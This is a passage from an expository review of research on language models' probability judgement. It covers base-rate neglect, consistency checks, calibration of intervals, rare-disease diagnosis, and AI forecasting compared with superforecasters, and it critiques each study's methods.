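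People often ignore the base rate. In a similar problem about breast cancer screening, the right answer is about 7%, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that even physicians give figures such as the hit rate instead. In the problems above, an answer of 90% would be 11 times too high for the more common disease and 1,000 times too high for the rarer one.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

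According to *CogBias* (2026), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 also neglected base rates, about as often as people do. It was about as likely as people to commit the **conjunction fallacy**, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. An example is giving "an earthquake will damage the dam and it will fail" a higher probability than "the dam will fail".

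Later models did better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites research by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke a rule of probability, compared with 58.5% of people's. Jhang's own study includes the 1% problem above. Short step-by-step arithmetic brought models close to the exact answers on the study's Bayesian problems.

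*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about current models. It tests them in a simulated science called ProteinWorld. A program invents classes of protein, hidden attributes and experiments, and connects them with random probabilities, so the model can't rely on anything it has read. The model starts with a probability for each class, chooses an experiment, sees the result and updates the probabilities. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but recent models using reasoning computed the probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a method such as simulation. Models that could run code approximated that answer correctly.

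An approximation can be good overall but poor for the least likely classes. Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between the exact probabilities and the model's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected increase in log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the exact ones. Like log loss, it changes little when very small probabilities are wrong. The approximate results, unlike the exact ones, may therefore contain such errors.

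### Whether a model's answers fit together

In most real questions, nobody states all the relevant probabilities, and the model has to infer some of them. Potash tested whether seven current models do this consistently. The test uses the law of total probability, the same rule that LawZero's training for Scientist AI would enforce:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Here $X$ is the event in question, and $z$ runs over the possible states of something nobody has observed. In one problem, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives its record of past reports. Potash asked for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if it is careful and if it is careless. The exact answers fit together:

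$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Each question went to the model in a separate call, so it could not adjust one answer to match another. Potash then calculated the **residual**, the gap in log-odds between the model's direct answer $\hat{P}(X)$ and the figure $D$ that its other answers imply:

$$r = \ln\frac{\hat{P}(X)}{1-\hat{P}(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}$$

If a model's direct answer were 35% but its other answers implied 30.7%, the residual would be about 0.2. A model can have a residual of zero and still be wrong if its errors are consistent with one another. Potash therefore separately compared the answers with the exact probabilities.

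| Model | Average size of residual (log-odds) | Average gap (percentage points) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 1,100 |

These averages cover both easy and hard problems. Some prompts stated every probability, while others used descriptions such as "usually" or "most sources are careful". The hardest problems involved claims that are true only if several linked parts are all true, for example that a company publishes a particular author and that the author writes about particular subjects. Potash replaced the real names with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory.

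| Problem | Residual with every probability stated, best to worst model | Residual with verbal descriptions, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a fault in a machine | 0.000 to 0.006 | 0.04 to 0.28 |
| Weighing reports from several sources | 0.000 to 0.055 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| Weighing reports on a claim with several parts | 0.01 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

When every number was stated, the models were almost perfectly consistent on the simpler problems, although there were only five of each kind. On claims with several parts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 remained consistent, with residuals of 0.01 and 0.05, but Claude Haiku 5.5 did not. So vague words are only part of the difficulty, because some models also lose consistency when combining many stated numbers.

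A residual can come from instability, where the answer changes with the wording of the question, or from a real inconsistency that remains when the question is reworded. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate the two. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average residual, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's inconsistencies persisted across wordings, and a fixed correction wouldn't remove them because they differed from item to item.

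Longer reasoning did not make answers more consistent. The two most consistent models reasoned least, though they differ from the others in many other ways. Within each model, the wording of a question that produced the most reasoning was no more likely than the other wordings to produce a consistent answer. This doesn't conflict with Filbry and colleagues' result, because they compared models with and without reasoning, whereas all of Potash's models reasoned before answering.

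The residual does have a practical use, because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. When it was above 0.5, the model's direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as when it was below 0.1. Part of this difference is automatic, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right. It is also impossible to tell from the residual alone which answer is more accurate. When the two disagreed, Gemini's direct answer was usually worse, while for Haiku the figure implied by its other answers was usually worse.

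None of this tests unlikely events. Potash kept only problems in which the target event and the unobserved states had probabilities between 10% and 90%, reasoning that consistency would be trivial near 0 or 1. That is true if gaps are measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds, where the step from 0.1% to 1% is larger than the step from 50% to 90%. Potash also treated every answer below 1% as 1% and every answer above 99% as 99%. If a model's direct answer was 0.01% and its other answers implied 1%, the residual would be zero even though the two probabilities differ by a factor of 100.

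Potash's problems also include no states with a probability below 5%. A model that ignored such states could do well on these problems and still badly underestimate the risk in cases like the dam in the discussion of Scientist AI, where most of the risk came from an unlikely hidden defect.

### Stronger evidence, lower probability

A model can do the arithmetic correctly and still respond to evidence in the wrong direction. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models from Google, Mistral and Anthropic on two simple rules, one of which was that a conjunction cannot be more likely than either of its parts. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke this rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

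The other rule was that a claim's probability should not fall as the evidence for it grows stronger. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a dam will fail this year in four versions of the same case, in which inspectors find no seepage, slight seepage, heavy seepage, or heavy seepage and cracks. If it answers 1%, 4%, 3% and 10%, the drop from 4% to 3% is a **dose-response reversal**. The name comes from medicine, where a larger dose of a drug should normally have a larger effect.

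The same five models made reversals 28% to 33% of the time in English. For the three that Cho and Koshiyama tested in ten languages, the rates ranged from 26% to 47%. Random answers would produce a reversal about half the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects single-step rules more easily than consistency across a sequence. Or some sequences may have been less clear-cut than intended, which would explain why such different models had similar rates. The models also answered each question in a separate message, so they could not compare one version of a case with the next.

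Reversals could cause serious harm when events are unlikely, because people often want to know whether a warning sign has raised a risk from, for example, 0.1% to 0.5%. But *OptimismBench* accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 100. A model that estimated a risk at 0.1% would have to round it to 0, which the instructions define as "virtually impossible".

The main experiment in *OptimismBench* asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as a student taking an exam. The score for each pair is

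$$\text{skew} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big)$$

The score measures how far a model's answers for success and failure add up to more than 100. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic. But a model that says 70 for success and 50 for failure scores +20, and so does one that says 50 for success and 70 for failure, so the results are better evidence of incoherence than of optimism. On average, fourteen models' answers added up to more than 100, by 4 to 17 points, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell short by 5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 8. When the prompt stated the chance, as in "the acceptance rate is 25%", every model's answers added up correctly.

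*OptimismBench* also tested how post-training affects stated probabilities, whereas most of the studies described so far measured its effect on token probabilities or sampled answers. Cho and Koshiyama compared pre-trained models with their post-trained versions. The total went down after post-training in all five Qwen pairs and up in all four Llama pairs. The total for Qwen3-14B went from 16 points too high to almost exactly right, and the total for Llama-3.2-3B went from 6 points too low to 19 too high. Post-training can evidently improve or worsen coherence, depending on the model and how its developers train it. The situations were meant to have probabilities of 20% to 80%, so the size of the effect on unlikely events is unknown.

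### Updating over many turns

Evidence often arrives over a long conversation. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and after each flip asked them to predict the next. If someone knows nothing about the coin in advance, the right probability of heads after $t$ flips with $h$ heads is

$$\frac{h+1}{t+2}$$

If all biases of a coin are equally likely at first, the probability of heads on the next flip after 100 flips with 25 heads is 25.5%. Researchers measured the probability that seven open models assigned to the token for heads. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, had 3 to 70 billion parameters, and are well behind current ones. Their probabilities generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often moved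 too far towards 0 or 1.

The overshooting is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks, because "Predict the next flip" calls for an outcome rather than a probability. As with the yes-or-no question about the Lisbon earthquake, putting nearly all the token probability on the likelier answer may reflect a better reading of the question than spreading it out.

Another task in *BayesBench* avoids this problem. The model saw one user's ratings of 50 films and had to work out which of four types of user this was, then predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models were generally better at identifying the type, but the probabilities they gave to the possible ratings were often further from the correct ones. Samanta and colleagues conclude that these models could infer the user's type and then fail to use it in their predictions. They did not test a small probability. The coins'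 true chances of heads were 25%, 50% and 75%, so the results don't show what probability of heads a model would give after 100 flips without a head, when the formula gives about 1%.

### When models treat rare things as impossible

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, test whether models' probability estimates are consistent with numbers the models supply themselves. The prompt describes a doctor and a nurse at one hospital, one male and the other female, without specifying who has which job. The model estimates the chance that the man is the doctor. The researchers then tell it that the man (or, in other runs, the woman) recently performed surgery, and it estimates the chance again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The researchers compare the second estimate with the result of applying Bayes'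 rule to the first estimate and these percentages.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, gave the share of nurses who perform surgery as exactly 0% in at least 99% of runs. If that were true, whoever performed the surgery would certainly be the doctor, but the models often gave a probability below 100%. When Claude gave this probability before giving the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, its median answer was 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Its median starting estimate that the man was the doctor was about 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. That increase implies that doctors are only about nine times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. If half of doctors operate, about 5% of nurses would too.

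When Claude gave the percentages first, it followed its own numbers and always answered 100%, which is what a figure of 0% implies. Vitali and Banaji also interpreted the models' answers socially, because both models later condemned a person who used the same statistical reasoning about men and women.

If a model rounds a small probability down to zero, no amount of evidence can correct the error. Suppose it starts with a 0% chance that a dam has a certain defect. The chance stays at 0% however many cracks inspectors find, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. If the model had started at 0.01%, two independent findings with likelihood ratios of 100 each would have raised the chance to 50%. People in the original version of the study usually allowed that some nurses perform surgery, so their estimates did not have this problem.

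### Choosing between gambles

People can know a small probability and still give it too much weight when they choose. Someone who pays four dollars for a 1% chance of winning a hundred, which is worth one dollar on average, is acting as if the chance were 4%. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe such choices, represents this with a formula that turns a stated probability $p$ into a weight $w(p)$:

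$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $\gamma$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. A value somewhat below 1 means the chooser overweights small probabilities, and a value above 1 means the chooser underweights them. Researchers estimate $\gamma$ by offering a model a series of gambles and finding the value that best explains its choices.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models and did not allow the two reasoning models to calculate expected values. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people without that restriction. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to some of their estimates.

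| Chooser | Source of the estimate | $\gamma$ | Weight given to a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Benchmark in Wang and colleagues | 0.685 | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Wang and colleagues | 0.814 | 14% |
| GPT-5-Mini | Wang and colleagues | 2.888 | 0.14% |
| People | Ge and colleagues | 0.79 | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Ge and colleagues | 0.81 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ge and colleagues | 2.17 | 0.7% |

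Taken literally, the estimates imply that some models slightly overweight small probabilities and others almost ignore them. But they are fragile. When Ge and colleagues used a different version of the theory, their estimate of $\gamma$ for the same people fell from 0.79 to 0.13. Their study also used only three pairs of gambles, each presented both as gains and as losses.

| Option A | Average payoff | Option B | Average payoff |
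|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

A chooser with GPT-5.1's estimated settings and one who weighted every probability correctly would both pick the option with the higher average payoff in all three pairs, so GPT-5.1's apparent overweighting may not be real. The lowest stated probability was 10%, so the study doesn't show how models weigh a chance of 1% or 0.1%.

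Ge and colleagues' stronger result is that reasoning models and conversational models chose differently. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of someone who always takes the higher average payoff. These models made nearly the same choices whichever option came first, and whether the gamble involved gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash had correlations below 0.5, and the order and framing of the options strongly affected their choices. The human participants' choices had a correlation of only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the higher average payoff.

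The gap widened when the models had to infer the chances from a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The conversational models changed their choices a great deal, while the leading reasoning models changed theirs only moderately. Short lists would be a poor way to test rare outcomes, since a payoff with a 1% chance would be missing from 82% of lists of 20.

Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference between conversational and reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical variant behaved like a reasoning model. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also found that models' choices largely followed average payoffs, although prospect theory best described the deviations from this pattern for eight of nine models.

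### Which explanation fits

These results mostly support the view that the errors come from how models are trained and questioned. Reasoning and code corrected many of the calculation errors, and mathematical training made choices between gambles more consistent. Models built on the same pre-training could not have improved so much if learning from text made calculation with probabilities impossible. The results are still compatible with the weaker claim that next-token prediction alone doesn't produce good probability judgement. The view that no forecaster can predict rare events reliably has little bearing here, because the problems supply the information a forecaster would lack.

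There are still two reasons to doubt that the faults are fixable. First, some current models are inconsistent when they have to infer part of the problem, and reasoning for longer doesn't help. Second, most of the experiments on consistency and choice used probabilities of 10% or more. The arithmetic is the same for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 as for 1%, so a model that can do one should be able to do the other, but rounding to whole percentages or to zero would cause far larger errors below 1%.

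## Can models supply rates from what they know?

Outside textbooks, few questions state the base rate. Someone who asks a model what a positive test result means, or how worrying a crack in a dam is, usually leaves the model to supply it. A model's ability to supply base rates is awkward to test, because it may have memorised any published rate.

### Statistics that nobody has published

Renda, Ross and Andreas avoided this problem in *OpenEstimate* (2025) by calculating 178 new statistics from large datasets on jobs, companies and the health of American adults. They defined subgroups by combining up to three attributes at random. For example, one question asks for the average weight of adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. A model is unlikely to have read the answer, but can reason towards it from related facts.

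Models had to answer with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. Suppose two models both estimate that 1% of dams have a hidden defect, but only the second is confident. A common way to describe uncertainty about a proportion is the beta distribution, which has two settings, $a$ and $b$. If inspectors then find $x$ defects in $n$ dams, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}$$

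Finding 5 defects in 100 dams raises the estimate from 1% to 3% when $a = 1$ and $b = 99$, but only to 1.04% when $a = 100$ and $b = 9{,}900$. If the true rate is 5%, the less confident model needs about 300 inspections to reach an estimate of 4%, and the more confident one needs about 30,000.

Renda and colleagues scored each distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier score for the question "Is the value at most $x$?" over every $x$. They divided this by the score of an estimate based on five random records from the same subgroup, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse than that estimate.

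| Model | Companies | Health | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

The smallest model did so badly partly because it misread the units. For the others, the ratios probably depend on the data as much as on the models. Salaries vary little within a subgroup, so five salaries give a good estimate. Company funding varies so much that, about half the time, o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than one based on 30 records. The models' estimates were also useful as a starting point. Combining o4-mini's prior with five records beat using the records alone in about 70% of cases in all three subjects.

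Renda and colleagues had GPT-4o and o4-mini give the distribution's parameters directly, five percentiles, or an average and a standard deviation. None of these formats was meaningfully better than the others, and changing the temperature, reasoning effort or instructions also made little difference.

Most of the targets were averages, such as salaries and cholesterol levels, so the study provides little evidence about unlikely events. Five records are also a poor standard of comparison for a small rate. If 0.1% of people have a condition, five random people will include no case 99.5% of the time. A model that knew only that the rate was below 1% would know about as much as someone who had seen 300 records without a case.

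### Ranges that miss the truth

Asking a model for a range indirectly tests how it handles small probabilities. A 99% interval for a number implies a 1% chance that the true value lies outside it.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested language models on FermiEval, a set of rough-estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10<sup>13</sup> for the pennies), and the models gave a range from a lowest to a highest power. The main tests used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time.

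The results for GPT-4o-mini also include intervals that the researchers built from its token probabilities for each power of ten.

| Interval requested | Implied chance of a miss | Misses, stated intervals | Misses, intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 37% | 15% |
| 95% | 5% | 41% | 11% |
| 99% | 1% | 36% | 10% |

The stated intervals missed the answer about equally often at every confidence level, so in effect the model did not distinguish a 10% chance of missing from a 1% chance. The intervals based on token probabilities did better, though at the 99% level they still missed ten times as often as they should have. Because wider intervals always catch more answers, the two methods were also compared on a proper score that penalises width. The token-probability intervals scored better than the stated ones at 95% and 99%, but worse at 90%.

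Epstein and colleagues explain the pattern with a "perception tunnel". They suppose that a model has inferred a sensible distribution but, each time someone asks, sees only a random slice of it and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice contains a share $\beta$ of the probability and the request is for an interval of level $1-\alpha$, the interval will contain the truth with probability

$$\beta(1-\alpha)$$

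With $\beta = 0.65$, a 90% interval would succeed 58.5% of the time and a 99% interval 64%. The success rate could never exceed 65%, whatever level was requested. This roughly fits the results, but so does a simpler explanation, that the model ignores the percentage and writes a range of its usual width. The tunnel theory suggests a remedy, which is to ask the model many times and combine the outer ends of its ranges. Epstein and colleagues prove that this would work if the theory were true, but they don't report testing the remedy.

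They did test **conformal correction**, which widens intervals using questions with known answers. On 500 such questions, they measured how far the true answer fell outside each interval. They then widened every new interval by the distance that would have captured the required share of those answers. On 500 other questions, this brought all three models' coverage close to the requested levels. At the 99% level, it also cut GPT-4o-mini's penalty score by 54%.

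The correction needs more known answers as the probabilities get smaller. For a 99% interval, the fifth-largest of the 500 distances determines the widening. A 99.9% interval would need at least 999 known answers, and with exactly 999, the largest distance would determine the widening. The method assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, and its guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one.

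### Newer models

Epstein and colleagues tested only small or older models, but two studies from April 2026 put similar questions to newer ones. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time. The figure was 43% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and under 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently improve the results. Conformal correction again brought coverage close to the target for most combinations of model and subject. Hobor and colleagues say it typically made the intervals two to five times as wide, but their formula implies twice that.

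Some of this overconfidence may come from the wording. The example prompt asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval", which in a survey report usually means the sampling margin of error. That margin can be much narrower than someone's uncertainty about a figure they are trying to recall.

The study also includes rates of health conditions and habits. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the true median was 40%. They did much better on conditions affecting fewer than 20% of people, which Hobor and colleagues call rare, beating a fixed guess of 50% in 97.5% of cases. But that guess is very easy to beat. If 1% of people have a condition, any answer below 50% is closer, even 40%, which is 40 times too high.

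*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports better results on 1,000 forecasts of numbers in the news, such as the size of a silver shortage. Models could search a collection of earlier articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the outcome 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Grok 4 and 75% for GPT-5.4. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. In a separate test of three models at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels, the share of outcomes inside the intervals fell further below the stated level as that level rose.

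Both studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. In *QuantSightBench*, where it had some background information but no search, its 90% intervals contained the outcome 65% to 73% of the time, depending on reasoning effort. That is far better than the 43% it achieved in the other study, where its intervals were supposed to be wider. The studies also covered different subjects, but a model's overconfidence evidently depends a great deal on what people ask and how. Neither study tested 99% intervals.

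### Rare diseases

To diagnose a patient, a model has to supply the rate of each disease and combine it with the patient's symptoms. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) compares models working alone as doctors with MoBayes, a system in which a separate program calculates the probabilities. In MoBayes, a small language model only phrases the questions and turns the patient's replies into data. The program has a table of how often each disease causes each symptom. After every reply, it applies Bayes' rule and chooses the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

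The main score, out of 100, combines how often a system commits to a diagnosis with how often those diagnoses are right. In the first test below, the researchers built MoBayes's table from about a million synthetic patient records. In the other two, they filled it by asking the same large model that also worked alone as the doctor.

| Source of MoBayes's table | System | Common diseases | Medium | Rare |
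|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | MoBayes | 95 | 84 | 83 |
| Synthetic records | GPT-5.4 alone | 67 | 80 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | MoBayes | 83 | – | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 alone | 95 | – | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MoBayes | 69 | – | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 88 | – | 79 |

In the first test, MoBayes's score fell by 12 points from common to rare diseases, and GPT-5.4's fell by 6. These scores don't support Kesmen and colleagues' claim that MoBayes did nearly as well on rare diseases as on common ones while GPT-5.4 got sharply worse. MoBayes still scored 22 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the rarest third of diseases, but only 13 of the 50 patients had one of those. MoBayes's first choice was right for nine of the 13, and GPT-5.4's was right for seven.

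The test with GPT-5.4's own table fits the claim better. MoBayes took its medical knowledge from GPT-5.4, yet its score hardly changed between common and rare diseases, while the score of GPT-5.4 alone fell by 20 points. Kesmen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 has the relevant knowledge but cannot use it consistently in conversation.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the tests with model-made tables used 50 patients drawn from a pool with equal numbers for every disease. Suppose two diseases explain a patient's symptoms equally well, and one is 200 times as common. In a clinic, a doctor who always chose the common one would be right in 200 out of 201 such cases. In a test with equal numbers of both, the same doctor would be right only half the time. GPT-5.4 may therefore have lost points for leaning towards common diseases, which a good doctor should do.

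An experiment with the synthetic records supports the same conclusion. When MoBayes started with equal probabilities for all diseases instead of realistic ones, its accuracy rose from 62% to 77% on the rarest third but fell from 76% to 65% on the middle third.

The simulation also helped MoBayes because, in the tests with model-made tables, the researchers fixed the disease and then drew each symptom independently, as MoBayes assumes. Real symptoms tend to occur together, so MoBayes would count related symptoms as separate evidence and become too confident. MoBayes also chooses from a fixed list of diseases, and GPT-5.4 did not have that list.

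### How much should an earlier estimate count?

Sometimes the starting probability comes from an earlier assessment. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, records of intensive-care patients and asked for the chance that each patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included a risk figure, presented without reasons as the model's own previous assessment. Raising this figure from 10% to 90%, with the patient's record unchanged, raised the model's estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. In a similar test about drugs that support blood pressure, the estimate rose by 24.5 points.

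How large this shift should be depends on what the figure adds to the patient's record. If it summarises information that is not in the record, it is a genuine prior. Under Bayes' rule, raising that prior from 10% to 90% multiplies the final odds by 81, whatever the record contains. The change in percentage points depends on how strongly the record indicates that the patient will need a ventilator.

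| Likelihood ratio of the record | Estimate from a 10% prior | Estimate from a 90% prior | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 10% | 90% | 80 |
| 9 | 50% | 98.8% | 49 |
| 25 | 73.5% | 99.6% | 26 |

On this reading, a shift of 26 points is right when the record is strong evidence and much too small when it is weak. But the figure probably added nothing, in which case the correct shift would be zero. The record summarised the previous 24 hours, and no patient had been in intensive care for longer than that, so the record already covered the measurements behind any earlier assessment.

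Another experiment in the study suggests that the model relied too much on earlier assessments. When the prompt included the model's real previous assessment, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Telling it that the assessment might be wrong or outdated did not help. Seven other open models also did slightly worse on average when they saw their earlier assessments.

This is weak evidence about more capable models, because Qwen3-8B had almost no skill at the task. Its Brier score was 0.281 without the earlier assessment and 0.284 with it, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Zeng and Zhang ran the 10%-to-90% test only on this model, with visible reasoning switched off. They also chose the patients so that half eventually needed a ventilator, and never supplied a figure below 10%.

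### Knowledge, expression or combination

A model can give a wrong probability because it lacks the relevant rate, misstates its uncertainty, or combines the rate badly with other evidence. The evidence is clearest for misstated uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini's stated intervals expressed less uncertainty than its token probabilities did. In *QuantSightBench*, GPT-5.4's intervals contained the outcome 68% of the time when the prompt specified no confidence level, and 75% when it specified 90%.

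*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive answers should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 135% to 243%, depending on the method, when the prompt attributed the answers to the user, and from 198% to 315% when it attributed them to the model. Missing knowledge cannot explain this gap, because who proposed an answer has no bearing on whether it is true. These results and the success of conformal correction favour the view that the problem comes from how models are trained and questioned.

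Missing knowledge is still part of the problem, because models did much better on some subjects than others. Reporting bias in the training text might explain the low health estimates, since few people write about an ordinary complaint that affects 40% of adults. However, Hobor and colleagues did not compare their results with how often each condition appears in text.

Text contains useful medical statistics. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, answered 719 multiple-choice diagnosis questions by counting how often each disease appeared near the patient's symptoms in a model's training text. Counting got 46.7% right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, a small model trained on that text, and 20% for guessing. But counting and the model were both right on only 24.8% of questions, little more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated, so the model had evidently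 learned something other than these counts.

The evidence that models combine probabilities badly is weaker, since the rare-disease tests may have penalised sensible reasoning and the intensive-care model could barely do its task. A better test for unlikely events would use drug side effects whose rates are on record. Researchers could ask a model for the rate of a side effect, then for the chance that a patient with certain symptoms has it, and for how common those symptoms are in patients with and without it. If the model correctly gives the rate as 0.1% but its answer about the patient doesn't follow from its other numbers, the fault is in how it combines them.

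The view that no forecaster can reliably predict rare events is barely relevant to rates that anyone with the dataset can count. It is more relevant to methods for correcting a model's estimates, because conformal correction needs many known answers to correct a small probability, and those answers do not exist for the rarest events.

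## Does skill at forecasting extend to unlikely events?

AI systems now forecast political and economic events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. The tournaments that support this claim average the results from all questions into one score, and errors among very small probabilities barely change that score. A system could therefore match the best people without being able to tell a 2% risk from a 0.1% one.

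### Level with the best people

The main comparison between models and superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes the two types. Software generates the 250 **dataset questions** from public statistics. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its recent 30-day average. The 250 **market questions** come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

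Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, and some sets are harder than others. The **difficulty-adjusted Brier score** allows for this by subtracting an estimate of each question's difficulty, $\gamma_j$, from the forecaster's squared error:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[(p_j - y_j)^2 - \gamma_j\big]$$

For a market question, $\gamma_j$ is the squared error of the market price, so a score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. For a dataset question, a statistical model estimates the question's difficulty from all forecasters' results, adjusting for each forecaster's skill. The leaderboard converts the result to a scale on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

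The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to the superforecasters 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute's earlier *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had projected parity for May 2027.

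The institute acknowledges a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so today's systems have never answered the same questions as them. The ranking relies on the difficulty adjustment to compare the two groups, and that comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answer the same new questions. It combines the ten best bots into one team and compares that team's forecasts with the professionals':

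$$\text{head-to-head score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters finished ahead of the bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The points are the difference between the two groups' log scores, which depend on the probability each group gave to what actually happened. A lead of 0.26 points means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was typically 99.7% of the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which corresponds to 82%. People still did better as individuals, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

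### Old human forecasts and borrowed prices

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the outcome, disputed the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 had little chance to update their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research has found that they do better in teams. It also argues that many market questions need no special judgement. For example, anyone with climate records can make a good estimate of how likely July 2026 is to be the warmest July ever measured.

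Metaculus's results weaken the objection about old forecasts. Its professional forecasters predicted current events and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, yet their lead still almost disappeared. They are a similarly select group to Good Judgment's superforecasters, though not the same people.

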